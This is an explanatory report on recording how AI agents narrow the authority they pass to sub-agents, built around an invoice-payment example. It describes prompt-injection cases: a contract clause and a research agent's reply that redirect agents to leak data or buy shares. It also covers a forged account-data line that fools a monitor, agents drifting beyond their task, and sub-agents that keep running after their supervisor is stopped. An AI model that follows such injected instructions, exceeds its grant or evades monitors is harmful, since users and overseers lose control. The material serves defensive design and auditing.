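# Audit logging of permission narrowing in autonomous agent systems

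## How agents pass on part of their authority

An AI agent is software, usually driven by a language model, that chooses and takes actions through tools on someone's behalf. A tool is any function the software can call, such as one that reads a database or creates a payment. When a job has several parts, an agent will often start or call another agent, called a sub-agent, to do one of them. The sub-agent needs some authority to do its part, but seldom all the authority the first agent holds. Audit logging of permission narrowing means recording how much authority each agent passed on and how much it held back, so that a reviewer can later determine what every agent was permitted to do when it acted.

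Delegation passes authority from one party to another so that the second can act for the first. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) takes its model of delegation from contract law, where a delegator assigns a duty, a delegate performs it and an obligee has a right to the performance. In the paper's version, a person delegates authority to an agent, which may pass parts of it to other agents. The grant can carry conditions. For example, an employee might let an email agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company network.

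Repeated delegation produces a delegation chain, which runs from the person or organisation that first granted authority to the agent that finally acts. *Bounded Agents* (2026) traces a typical chain from a user to an orchestrator (an agent that plans and assigns the work), then to a sub-agent, then to a tool. Authority should shrink at every hop, and an attacker may get in at any of them.

Permission narrowing reduces the scope of a grant of authority, at delegation or later. Security papers also call it attenuation. Scope means the actions, resources, limits and time that the grant covers. Ibrahim and Li give the example of an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets.

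A scope limits an agent only if an enforcement point refuses actions that fall outside it. The enforcement point is a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action, often after checking a token (a signed credential listing what its holder may do). It has to sit outside the model because an attacker can hijack the model through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document or message that the agent will read. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a summary of a confidential contract. The orchestrator hands the formatting to a worker, but the contract contains a malicious clause with instructions to send all restrictive covenants to an outside address. If the worker's grant lists the reply to the user as its only permitted destination, the enforcement point refuses the transfer even if the model attempts it. In the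 paper's tests, two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 injected runs, and the enforcement point blocked every attempt.

An instruction in a prompt does not by itself narrow a sub-agent's permissions. If an agent tells a sub-agent to spend no more than 500 euros but the payment system would still accept 5,000, the sub-agent's permissions have not changed.

### The ways to reduce authority

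A delegating agent, or the service that issues tokens for it, can cut a scope along several dimensions, alone or together.

| Reduction | The agent holds | The sub-agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | Read, edit and send documents | Read documents |
| Fewer resources | All support records | Customer case 123 |
| Limits on arguments or amounts | Email to any address | Email to addresses inside the company |
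| Shorter life | Until the end of the day | Ten minutes |
| Fewer uses | Any number of calls | One call |
| No right to delegate further | May start sub-agents | May not start any |

Some designs turn this into a rule that software can check. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed reference architecture, sets four conditions for a parent grant p and a child grant c:

- Perm(c) ⊆ Perm(p): the child's permissions are a subset of the parent's.
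- Scope(c) ⊆ Scope(p): so are the resources it covers ("scope" has a tighter meaning in this formula than elsewhere).
- Budget(c) ≤ Remaining budget(p): the child cannot spend more than the parent has left.
- End(c) ≤ End(p): the child's authority ends no later than the parent's.

If each child's budget is checked separately, the children together can exceed the parent's limit. A parent with 1,000 euros left could start three children with 500 euros each, and each would pass the check even though together they could spend 1,500. The AOS design therefore requires that the budgets of children running at the same time add up to no more than the parent has left, and that the system do this accounting in one indivisible step. If a sub-agent needs more than its parent holds, the system sends the request to an independent authority for a new grant, because the parent cannot delegate what it does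 not have.

*DelegateGuard* limits authority along different dimensions. Each grant specifies its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may carry, the permitted operations and destinations, the remaining depth of delegation, and whether anyone has withdrawn the grant. In the contract case, the orchestrator's purpose is summarising. It may read, transform, transmit and delegate, and it may send to the user or to internal systems. It can create a formatter whose purpose is limited to formatting the summary, whose operations are limited to transforming and transmitting, and whose only permitted destination is the user. If the orchestrator asks to add the outside address, the request fails immediately, before the worker has received anything. The prototype omits expiry times, though Tran-Truong and colleagues note that a deployment could add them as another dimension.

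These two designs differ on whether a child agent may have exactly the same authority as its parent. The AOS conditions all allow equality, so such a child passes. In *DelegateGuard* the remaining depth must fall at every hop, so a child is always narrower in at least that respect, even if everything else is copied. An O'Reilly article goes further and says a sub-agent should receive strictly fewer permissions than its parent. A log entry reading "narrowing check passed" would therefore mean something different under each rule, and under the AOS conditions it could appear even when no permissions had been narrowed.

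### An example with invoices

Dana works in a finance department and uses an agent, A, to handle supplier invoices. A token service issues the credentials. Each amount below is the maximum for a single payment.

- At 10:00 Dana lets A read all invoices and create payments up to 5,000 euros, until 12:00.
- At 10:01 A asks for a sub-agent, B, to read supplier 88's invoices and pay up to 1,000 euros. The token service grants the reading and 500 euros, until 10:30.
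- At 10:10 Dana withdraws A's payment authority.
- At 10:12 B pays 300 euros.

At 10:01, A requested a payment ceiling for B equal to one fifth of its own, and the token service granted half of that amount. B also received access to only one supplier's invoices instead of all of them, and for 29 minutes instead of A's remaining 119. Dana's decision at 10:10 was also a narrowing, although it involved no delegation. A lost its right to pay but kept its right to read invoices.

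At 10:12, B's own grant still covered the payment, since 300 euros is below 500 and the grant had 18 minutes left to run. But B's right to pay came through A, and A no longer had that right. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a proposed security model for chains of agents, distinguishes the bound of authority that a delegation confers from the part of it that the agent can exercise now. B's bound was 500 euros. The part it could exercise at 10:12, its authority in force, depended on every grant, limit, expiry and withdrawal along the chain, and on how the system treats a withdrawal higher up.

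Published designs handle withdrawal differently. In *DelegateGuard*, a withdrawal invalidates the whole subtree, so the enforcement point would refuse B's payment even though nobody had withdrawn B's own grant. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* allows for a delay before a withdrawal reaches a disconnected task, and has the delegation record state the longest delay the system tolerates. Two minutes might or might not fall within that limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a fresh check against current authority at every privileged action, especially after handoffs and delays. It also warns that sub-agents may carry on unseen after someone stops their supervising agent. The four entries above do not show which of these rules Dana's company follows, or whether the payment system had received the withdrawal by 10:12, so the question remains open.

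### What happens by default

The evidence on how often agents pass on less authority than they hold covers the defaults of the software developers build with, not a count of systems in use. In *Delegation Without Trust* (August 2026), Dantuluri and Sundi examined three widely used frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They drew up eight security requirements, including that each delegation can only narrow scope, never widen it.

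They tested LangGraph by running the scenario in a real workflow, with a scripted agent in place of the model, and observing what reached the tools. For CrewAI and AutoGen they read the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the 28 July 2026 revision of the specification. Reading is a reasonable way to look for a missing feature, but it leaves more room for error than running the scenario.

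Neither MCP nor any of the three frameworks narrows authority at each hop by default. The frameworks met none of the eight requirements. MCP did better, with short-lived tokens that are each tied to one server, but it has no mechanism for reducing authority as one agent delegates to another. The paper's two tables differ about MCP on key rotation, withdrawal and audit, so those entries need checking, but both mark narrowing as absent. Dantuluri and Sundi are fair to the frameworks, none of which claims to be an authorisation system. Developers can add narrowing themselves if they know it is missing.

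The same paper tries to show the effect of the omission by comparing two systems written for the test. In the default runtime, the first agent receives one broad credential and passes it unchanged to every sub-agent. The alternative adds an authorisation broker, about 160 lines of Python, that issues a new and narrower token at each hop. The test ran 2,000 randomised delegation scenarios in an environment with 8,100 possible actions and counted how many a compromised sub-agent could reach. It could reach all 8,100 in every scenario under the default runtime, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker.

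That ratio should be read with caution because the environment was synthetic and the 8,100 follows directly from the design of the baseline, in which an agent holds the full credential and can therefore do everything it permits. A larger environment would have widened the gap. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and put more weight on the more robust point that narrowing ties a sub-agent's reach to its task, so that it does not grow with every system the organisation adds, as it would without narrowing. They did not test with a live model, and they have not released the broker, so nobody else can rerun the comparison. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product in this area that the paper describes at some length.

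Much of the supporting testimony also comes from people with a commercial interest. Kolhe (2026), who leads the AI agent security business at the identity company Okta, writes in *Control the Chain, Secure the System* that frameworks typically leave developers to manage narrowing by hand. The O'Reilly article says almost no current tooling enforces narrowing by default, and its author is developing a protocol to do so. They agree with one another and may well be right. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also finds that authority often passes down a chain without explicit narrowing, but cautions that the call to narrow at each hop is a design intuition shared by a few early sources and that the field has not yet settled on it.

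NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency, describes people giving agents their own passwords or long-lived keys that open a whole service, or running them under a local user account with all of its permissions. Such an agent starts with far more authority than its task requires, and any sub-agent that inherits the credential gets all of that authority. NIST points to specifications in development that are meant to reduce authority as it passes along a chain of people and agents.

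Narrowing restricts what a sub-agent can do with its own authority, but it does not stop the sub-agent from persuading an agent with more permissions to act, a limit that advocates sometimes blur. Kolhe recounts a demonstration by security researchers at Unit 42 in which a financial assistant asked a malicious research agent for market news. The research agent hid instructions in its reply, and the assistant bought ten shares while the user saw only a news summary. Kolhe blames missing narrowing and says the research agent had inherited access to the buying tool. In Kolhe's own account of the steps, however, the assistant made the trade. Taking the buying tool away from the research agent would not have helped, because the assistant would still have had it.

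### Audit logs, traces and live monitoring

An audit log is a record kept so that someone other than the actor can later establish what happened and under what authority. Many teams that run agents already keep a trace, which records which operation caused which and is used mainly for debugging. A trace of Dana's morning would show that A started B, that B called the payment tool at 10:12, and perhaps how many milliseconds the call took. It would not normally show the 500-euro ceiling, and, as the O'Reilly article observes of ordinary logs, a record that one service called another does not prove that anyone authorised the delegation.

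Live monitoring serves a different purpose, which is to watch agents while they act and raise an alarm, or step in, when behaviour looks wrong. Suppose B made forty payments of 499 euros in ten minutes. A reviewer checking them against B's scope would find nothing wrong, because each is under the ceiling, but a decent monitor should have flagged the pattern by the third or fourth payment. A single payment of 300 euros would not normally trigger an alarm, even if B had lost the right to make it, and only a record of grants and withdrawals can show whether B still had that right.

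A reviewer may have reason to distrust the agent, so the agent must not control the log. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's October 2026 design tenets call for a trail that the agent cannot alter and that is tamper-evident, meaning that later changes or deletions would show. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives an example of what such a trail could hold. An agent assigned to analyse one document tries to write to the user's mailbox, and the enforcement point refuses. The record contains the delegation chain, the bounds at each step, the attempted write and the refusal, so an auditor can find exactly where the agent exceeded its authority.

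A list of who authorised whom does not show the limits on each agent's authority. *Bounded Agents* notes that an existing standard for exchanging tokens can record a whole series of acting parties without reducing what any of them may do. A log could correctly state that Dana authorised A and A authorised B without showing whether B could pay 500 euros or 5,000. The log therefore needs to record each reduction of scope when it happens, whether at a delegation or at a later withdrawal like Dana's. It also needs an entry for each delegation that reduces nothing. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds no sign of narrowing cannot tell whether B received everything A had or the logging failed.

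## Why ordinary logs do not show what an agent was allowed to do

A reviewer looking at sub-agent B's payment of 300 euros at 10:12 has four questions to answer:

1. Under which delegation did B make the payment?
2. What did that delegation permit at 10:12?
3. Who had reduced it, and when?
4. Did the payment stay inside what was left?

An auditor must first identify which grant B was using, then look up that grant's limit, and then check the payment against it.

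*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) sets a similar test, in which an independent reviewer should be able to determine whether each access was authorised when it occurred and whether the chain behind it was valid, with no escalation or stale authority. The paper adds two questions that no single log entry could answer: whether all the accesses together stayed within policy, and whether the requester was entitled to the final result.

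### What ordinary logs contain

The payment system's application log would probably record the time, the amount, the supplier and the account that made the request, but it might not identify B. According to the O'Reilly article, when three agents share a service account, their actions look the same in the logs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an incomplete log that does identify the acting agent. One agent hands a task to another, which runs a third-party add-on that calls an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task.

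*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "attribution gap" for the problem that every agent in the chain has a valid identity, yet nobody can trace the final call back to a task that a person authorised. Agents in the middle of the chain may also discard or summarise the approved scope when they pass the work along.

A trace can show which agent started another. Many tracing tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard that records each operation as a "span" linked to the span that caused it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still marked as in development, lists what to record when software creates an agent: the model and its provider, the server, the agent's name, identifier, version and description, and optionally its system instructions. The list has no attribute for the agent's permissions. The closest item is the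 system instructions, but these do not control what a payment system, for example, will let the agent do.

The AI company Anthropic documents the telemetry of its coding agent, Claude Code. When the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's spans nest under the parent's, which shows the ancestry. Each tool call also has a span for the time spent waiting for a permission decision. By default, the spans leave out what the agent passed to the tool, which in Dana's case would include the amount. In team channels, where the agent works under an identity shared by the whole organisation, Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to identify who gave it the task. For Cowork, another of its agent products, Anthropic exports events with a permission mode and a classifier's verdict on the call. These labels help explain how the product reached a decision, but they do not give the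 limits of a grant.

| Question about B's payment | Application log | Trace | Session identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under which delegation? | At best, the account B used | That A started B | Which events share a session |
| What did it permit at 10:12? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who had reduced it? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Did the payment stay inside? | The amount, but no limit to compare it with | The call, perhaps without the amount | Nothing |

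The token service may keep its own log, and a list of the tokens it issued would be the best place to look for the missing limits. The reviewer would still need something in the payment log that identifies the right token.

### Six events and two delegations

Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that, in general, an analyst cannot work out the delegation from everything else in the log. In their example, one agent works under two delegations, d1 and d2, during overlapping periods. It uses file storage (Drive), a chat service (Slack) and a company wiki (Confluence), and leaves six events in two traces, T1 and T2.

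| | Event | Trace | Division by trace | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a Drive file | T1 | d1 | d1 |
| 2 | Reads a Slack channel | T2 | d2 | d2 |
| 3 | Reads another Drive file | T1 | d1 | d1 |
| 4 | Reads a Confluence page | T2 | d2 | d2 |
| 5 | Posts to Slack | T2 | d2 | d1 |
| 6 | Writes to Drive | T1 | d1 | d2 |

The paper's example mistakenly presents the same division of events as two different ones. The first gives d1 everything in trace T1 and the second gives d1 everything that happened in Drive, but the three Drive events are exactly the three events in T1. The argument works with a different alternative to the division by trace, such as the one in the last column of the table, which swaps events 5 and 6.

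Both divisions are plausible as office work. In the division by trace, the agent reads two files and writes a third under d1, then reads a chat and a wiki page and posts a message under d2. In the alternative division, it reads the two files and posts to Slack about them under d1, and reads the chat and the wiki page and writes them up in Drive under d2. Suppose d1 did not permit writing to Drive and d2 did. Event 6, the write to Drive, is then a breach under the division by trace but permitted under the alternative, and the log is identical in both cases. There are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to split six events between two delegations with at least one event each, and nothing in this log rules out any of them.

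The general result needs only a little notation. Let E be the set of logged events, C the causal links between them, and attr the attributes logged with each event, such as the actor, tool, resource and time. Let R be the true assignment of events to delegations. The proposition states that if attr does not encode delegation, two different assignments R and R′ can produce exactly the same (E, C, attr), so no method can recover R from the log alone. The proof constructs such a pair:

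1. Take any log with at least two events, and two delegations d1 and d2.
2. Choose two different subsets of the events, S and S′, neither of them empty and neither the whole log.
3. Let R assign S to d1 and all other events to d2. Let R′ assign S′ to d1 and all other events to d2.
4. R and R′ differ because S and S′ differ. The log consists only of (E, C, attr), which does not depend on the assignment, so it is the same under both.

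If a log omits a fact and nothing in the log depends on that fact, nobody can recover it from the log. That condition does not always hold. If each delegation has its own token and the payment system logs the token's identifier, the delegation can be identified from the log. If an agent never works under two delegations at once, the timestamps are enough to separate them. But the default runtime in Dantuluri and Sundi's test passed one credential unchanged to every sub-agent, and such a system has no separate token identifier to log.

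### Trace and session identifiers

A trace groups calls by cause, which may not match how they were authorized. A single delegation may cover calls with no causal link between them, such as parallel searches or a retry an hour later, and these end up in separate traces. A trace may also contain several delegations. For example, if agent A has a limit of 5,000 euros and starts agent B with a limit of 500 euros, B's payment belongs to A's trace. A reviewer who treated the whole trace as one unit of authority would check that payment against A's limit instead of B's.

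Session identifiers have similar problems. OpenTelemetry defines its version, the conversation identifier, as a way to store and correlate the messages of a conversation. Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why such an identifier cannot stand in for a delegation. Agents running in different environments produce separate sessions for the same delegated job, retries can add more sessions, and a flat identifier cannot show that one delegation came from another. Dana's example suggests a fourth reason. She withdrew A's payment authority at 10:10, but a session that began at 10:00 would have had the same identifier before and after the withdrawal.

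Developers could add a delegation identifier to their existing traces as metadata. Mishra and Sharad consider this a sensible way to carry the identifier but insufficient by itself, because the tracing standard does not specify who may create identifiers or how a sub-agent's identifier relates to its parent's. It also does not specify whether a blank field means that the agent had no delegation or that the logging failed. In their own scheme, a gateway creates or validates each identifier, binds it to an authenticated person or service, and explicitly marks missing delegation as unknown.

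### How badly reconstruction fails in simulation

The proof shows that reconstruction can fail, but not how often. Mishra and Sharad tried to measure this on synthetic logs, with 10,000 simulated users, 100,000 agents and 3,000 runs of each of three workflows. In the first workflow, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and combines the results. In the second, agents start other agents and delegate to them. The third has many retries and changes of approach. Between 60 and 80 per cent of events carried a trace identifier.

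They compared three ways of grouping events by delegation: by trace alone, by closeness in time, and by a hybrid that merges trace and session groups using time, user, agent and tool. They describe the hybrid as the strongest and as an approximation of current security practice. Ambiguity is the number of groupings consistent with the log, so 1 is ideal. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method finds. The table gives median ambiguity, then median recall, with the 5th percentile of recall in brackets.

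| Workflow | Trace only | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | 1; recall 0.06 (0.03) | 169; recall 1 (0.79) | 1,543; recall 1 (1) |
| Cooperating agents | 1; recall 1 (0.50) | 10,856; recall 1 (1) | 107,718; recall 1 (1) |
| Retries | 1; recall 0.04 (0.03) | 130; recall 1 (0.68) | 1,107; recall 1 (1) |

These figures come from the paper's results table, but two of them differ from the paper's text. The text gives the ambiguity of 10,856 for the trace-only method, while the table lists it under the time window. The table is more likely to be right, because the paper reports elsewhere that each delegation in the cooperating-agents workflow produced one connected trace, so grouping by trace should work well there. The text also says the hybrid's recall fell to 0.79 at the 5th percentile on parallel reads, but the table lists that figure under the time window too. It is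 less clear which is right in this case, and the difference matters more. If the text is correct, the hybrid, which is the best available method, loses about a fifth of the events for some delegations, whereas the table shows it losing none at that percentile.

The measures have weaknesses. The trace-only method has an ambiguity of 1 on parallel reads but finds only 6 per cent of a typical delegation's events, so a method can be unambiguous and still miss nearly all of them. Recall does not penalise a method for including unrelated events, so a method that put every event into one group would score 1. The results do not include a count of events wrongly attributed to a delegation, which is the error a reviewer should worry about before blaming anyone. Ambiguity is also defined as a property of the log, so it is unclear why it should change with the method.

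In the simulation, the median delegation's events fell into 35 disconnected causal pieces with parallel reads and 55 with retries. These numbers depend on the simulator's settings, which Mishra and Sharad call a stress test and do not claim are typical of real systems. Still, the results show that a single trace might contain only a small part of what an agent did under one grant.

Mishra and Sharad's own scheme scores a perfect 1 on both measures, but this is not a finding. As they say openly, the score follows from the design, because the gateway that writes the delegation identifier into each event also supplies the correct answers for the test. The score also applies only to events that pass through the gateway, which covered 80 per cent of tool calls in the synthetic runs.

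### A delegation identifier does not state the scope

With a reliable delegation identifier, the reviewer can link the payment to the delegation B was using, but someone still has to look up what that delegation permitted.

The event format in the paper's Appendix B has no field for what an agent was allowed to do. Its required fields cover the time, the event, the delegation, the person who originated the authority, the agent, the tool and the kind of action. The optional field "principal_scope" classifies the target of an action, for instance as inside or outside the organisation, not the scope of the agent's authority. The vocabulary of actions includes "revoke", but its examples, such as removing a collaborator or disabling a link, concern access to a document. A log in this format could correctly record B's payment under B's delegation but omit the 500 euro figure and Dana's withdrawal.

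The omission affects drift detection, which Mishra and Sharad propose as a use for their log. Drift occurs when an agent gradually does more than its original task required. In their example, an agent asked to summarise quarterly sales goes on to read the employee pay table. Without a recorded scope, their simple detector takes the agent's early behaviour as the baseline and flags serious departures from it that no new approval explains. If the agent read the pay table in its first minute, the detector would include that in the baseline.

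Other designs do include the authority itself. The sample audit event in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists authorisation scopes next to the identities of the calling and called agents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a record that contains the active permission, any user approval and how many times the agent has used that approval. *SARC* (2026) goes furthest and requires every entry to state the authority common to the whole chain at the moment of execution. B's entry at 10:12 would then show no authority to pay, assuming the system had already applied Dana's withdrawal.

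Even a complete list of current permissions can leave out the grants they came from, which a reviewer will need later. *ResidualAuth* (2026) builds pairs of cases in which the current permissions are identical and the same withdrawal follows, yet afterwards an action is allowed in one case and forbidden in the other because the permissions came from different grants. Dana's withdrawal would end B's right to pay if B held it only through A, but not if Dana's manager had separately given B the same right. A list of B's permissions at 10:09 would be the same in both cases.

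### What recorded agent runs contain

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing records of agent runs contain enough history to check a rule about authority. They fed a monitoring program runs that others had already recorded for three safety benchmarks, without rerunning any agents. AgentDojo tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, STAC contains chains of harmless-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one, and R-Judge is a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

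The monitor checked five rules, each requiring an earlier approval for a risky action, such as deleting something or sending money. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC chains and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. All three collections showed the order of the calls but had no real timestamps.

When a log records no approvals, a rule that transfers require approval flags every transfer. The monitor caught 70.1 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but it also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 22.0 to 37.8). In the banking tasks, where ordinary work is largely moving money, it flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs. A reviewer could use such a monitor to choose which runs to read first, but it flags far too many harmless runs to be usable as an automatic block.

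More context in the record reduced false alarms. When Kekatos and colleagues changed the banking rule to flag only transfers to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data, false alarms from that rule alone fell from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs. Detection fell less, from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. (The 79.2 per cent of harmless runs given above is the false alarm rate for all five rules together.) However, an attacker could exploit the new rule by planting a single line that looked like account data, which made the monitor accept the attacker's payee in 94 per cent of the transfers it had previously flagged. This attack failed when the monitor trusted only replies to lookups that the agent had actually made, and detection did not fall.

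Because the logs lack timestamps, they cannot be used to check whether a permission had expired. To demonstrate such checks, the team had to write its own logs, including one with a rule that consent lasts 24 hours. The same export passed the check 12 hours after consent and failed it 48 hours after. Timing also matters for B's grant, which covered a payment at 10:12 but would not have covered an identical one at 10:31.

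None of this measures the logs that companies keep in production. AgentDojo gives the agent one message and lets it work alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything. As a control, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks in which the agent must get confirmation before changing anything. They found explicit permission before the change in 52.5 per cent of the runs, so agent records can contain approvals when the task requires them. Shah and Kathrotia cite the replay study as evidence about agent logs in general, but the study can't support a claim that broad.

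An approval also covers less than a grant does. It may show that a person agreed to one payment, but not how much authority the agent held or who had reduced it. The study ends by proposing twelve fields for future logs, including a timestamp and an approval identifier, but none is a delegation identifier or a statement of scope.

### If enforcement works, is the record still necessary?

One objection to logging scopes is that if the enforcement point never makes a mistake, every action it allows is within the agent's authority, and the log only confirms this. The objection has some force, because good enforcement prevents harm that a log can only record. An organisation that had to choose between them should choose enforcement.

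Still, perfect enforcement shows only that some valid delegation covered the action, not which one. Mishra and Sharad say that organisations need to know what agents did under each delegation even if enforcement is correct. In the six-event example, the write to Drive may have been allowed because d2 permitted it. That does not help someone who has found that d1 was a mistake and wants to undo everything the agent did under it.

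An enforcement point also applies whatever scope it receives. If the token service had mistakenly granted B 5,000 euros, a payment of 3,000 would have gone through, and enforcement would have worked as designed. To find the error, a reviewer would need to know what A requested for B and what the service granted.

The assumption that enforcement worked also needs evidence. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an invented case in which a firm requires a person to approve a grant before an agent emails an attachment outside the company. For one email, the agent's own log contains a confirmation from the chat window that looks like an approval, and the mail gateway delivered the message. But the authorisation server, which issues the grants, has no record of a grant covering that email. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim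 that every such email followed the rule. For another email, a storage migration had destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour. Zhao and colleagues call this case "undecidable" because the email may well have been authorised, but nobody can now establish it.

Enforcement systems can produce much of the missing evidence themselves. The design in *Agentao* (2026) logs a permission decision for every attempted tool call, but an entry that reads only "allowed" would not help a reviewer much. *Faramesh* (2026) counts a decision record as complete only if someone can repeat the authorisation decision from it and check it for tampering, without access to the agent's reasoning or to any live system. For B's payment, the record would need to include the 500-euro ceiling, the 10:30 expiry and whether the enforcement point had received Dana's withdrawal. The enforcement point must check the ceiling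 and the expiry to decide whether B may pay, so it can log them at the same time.

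## What to record when authority is reduced

When A requested authority for B at 10:01, the token service used A's existing grant, A's request, and the company's policy on sub-agents. A narrowing record stores copies of the relevant parts of all three alongside the result. This information is all available at 10:01, but a month later A's token will have expired and someone may have rewritten the policy.

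### The fields and the questions they answer

| Field | Review question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | Which entry is this? | A later correction or withdrawal cannot point to it |
| Delegation and parent delegation | Which grant is this, and which grant did it come from? | Nobody can follow B's authority back to Dana |
| Delegator, recipient, and whom they act for | Who gave authority to whom, on whose behalf? | Several agents' actions blur together under one account |
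| Scope before | What did the delegator hold? | B's 500 euros could be a reduction, a copy or an escalation |
| Scope requested | What did the delegator ask for? | A's own restraint and the token service's cuts look the same |
| Scope granted | What could the recipient do? | The reviewer has nothing to check the payment against |
| What the reduction removed | What did the recipient not get? | Each reviewer has to work it out again |
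| Limits and expiry | How much, how often, until when? | A payment at 10:31 looks as good as one at 10:12 |
| Right to delegate further | Could B start agents of its own? | An agent started by B could be legitimate or not |
| Task or purpose | What was the authority for? | A permitted but unrelated action attracts no attention |
| Cause | Did a policy, a person or an agent bring about the reduction? | Nobody knows whom to ask or what to fix |
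| Policy version | Which rules applied? | The reviewer judges the decision by today's rules |
| Deciding component | What approved the result? | If that component was faulty, nobody can find its other decisions |
| Enforcement | What refuses actions outside the scope? | A sentence in a prompt can pass for a limit |
| Time | When did the change take effect? | Nobody can put the grant, the withdrawal and the payment in order |

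Scope takes up three rows because the 500 euros B received doesn't show how much A held or requested. If A had requested its full 5,000 euros instead of 1,000, B might still have received 500, but the reviewer would see that A had tried to pass on everything it held.

The scope before the reduction is worth copying into the record, even though a reviewer could look it up in the record of Dana's grant to A, because the copy shows which version of that grant the token service used. Suppose A had asked for B's authority at 10:11, a minute after Dana's withdrawal, and the token service was still using an outdated version. The record would show A holding a right to pay that Dana had already removed, which would make the fault obvious. Some limits also run down with use, such as the remaining budget in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, and the parent's original grant doesn't show the current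 figure.

The scope fields should include conditions as well as amounts. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed grants to agents, lets a grant specify times of day, a particular session, and whether a person must confirm each action. A sub-agent's grant may add conditions but not drop any, so an action that needed confirmation cannot become automatic further down the chain. Software that fills in the "removed" field has to treat conditions and permissions differently, because adding a condition reduces authority while adding a permission increases it. A log that listed only permissions would show no change when someone adds a confirmation step.

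The right to delegate further also needs careful wording. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong et al.) uses depth to mean the number of delegations still available to the holder, so a grant with depth zero cannot produce another. *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent identity and delegation, sets one maximum for the whole chain, three by default, which does not decrease with each delegation. An entry that reads "depth 2" could therefore mean two more delegations or two in total. Wording such as "B may not delegate" or "one further delegation allowed" avoids this ambiguity.

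The sample grant in the AOS paper shows a simple way to record the policy version, by naming "enterprise-rbac-policy-v12" as its source. *Agent Audit Logs Need a Causal Commit Log, Not Just Tool Traces*, a post by the access-control company Permit.io, which sells a gateway that produces such logs, argues that a reviewer needs the exact version to replay a decision. That is right, but the reviewer also needs the scopes, because running version 12 again gives the same answer only with the original inputs. The post's list of minimum fields includes the policy, its version and an allow or deny verdict, but not what the agent held or received.

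The cause field should distinguish a rule that applied automatically from a decision by a person or an agent. If it names a person, the log should include evidence that the person made the decision. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala says that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button, and recommends recording what the person saw on screen.

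Most of these fields also apply when authority is reduced without a delegation. The entry for Dana's decision at 10:10 would have no recipient. It would identify A as the agent affected, give A's scope before the decision (read all invoices, pay up to 5,000 euros) and after it (read all invoices), and name Dana as the cause.

### The complete record for B

A complete record has to include details that the story of Dana's morning left out, such as whom B could pay and whether B could start its own agents. The entry for 10:01 could look like this, starting with the scope.

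| Scope | A held | A requested for B | B received | Removed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | All suppliers | Supplier 88 | Supplier 88 | All other suppliers | A's choice |
| Create payments, ceiling for each | 5,000 euros | 1,000 euros | 500 euros | Payments above 500 euros | A's choice down to 1,000, then policy |
| Payee | Any supplier | Any supplier | Any supplier | Nothing | None |
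| Number and total of payments | No limit | No limit | No limit | Nothing | None |
| End | 12:00 | 10:30 | 10:30 | 90 minutes | A's choice |
| Start sub-agents | Yes | Not stated | No | The right to delegate | Policy default |

The other fields identify the delegation and the parties, and show how the decision came about.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | N-58 |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 10:01:07, UTC+2; in force immediately |
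| Delegation | D-2, under D-1 (Dana to A) |
| Delegator, recipient, on behalf of | A, B, Dana |
| Outcome | Partial grant |
| Deciding component | Token service |
| Policy | Sub-agent payments, version 7 |
| Token | T-2 |
| Enforcement | Invoice database: supplier and expiry. Payment system: ceiling and expiry. Token service: no sub-agents |
| Purpose, as A stated it | "Pay supplier 88's overdue invoices" |
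| Instruction in B's prompt, with no enforcement | "Pay only supplier 88" |

Here is an example record in plain words. Dana's agent A had authority until noon to read every supplier's invoices, pay any supplier up to 5,000 euros at a time, and start other agents. At 10:01 it requested a sub-agent, B, that could read supplier 88's invoices and make payments of up to 1,000 euros until 10:30. The token service applied version 7 of the company's policy, lowered the payment limit to 500 euros, and did not let B start other agents. The invoice database and the payment system would refuse anything beyond those limits. A said the authority was for paying supplier 88's overdue invoices, and B was prompted to pay nobody else, but the payment system would have accepted any supplier and any number of payments.

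The supplier limit applied only to reading, but a reader who saw only "supplier 88, 500 euros" would probably assume that it applied to payments too. The rows marked "Nothing" are meant to prevent that mistake. If the 300 euros at 10:12 went to supplier 91, B ignored its instructions but stayed within its own grant.

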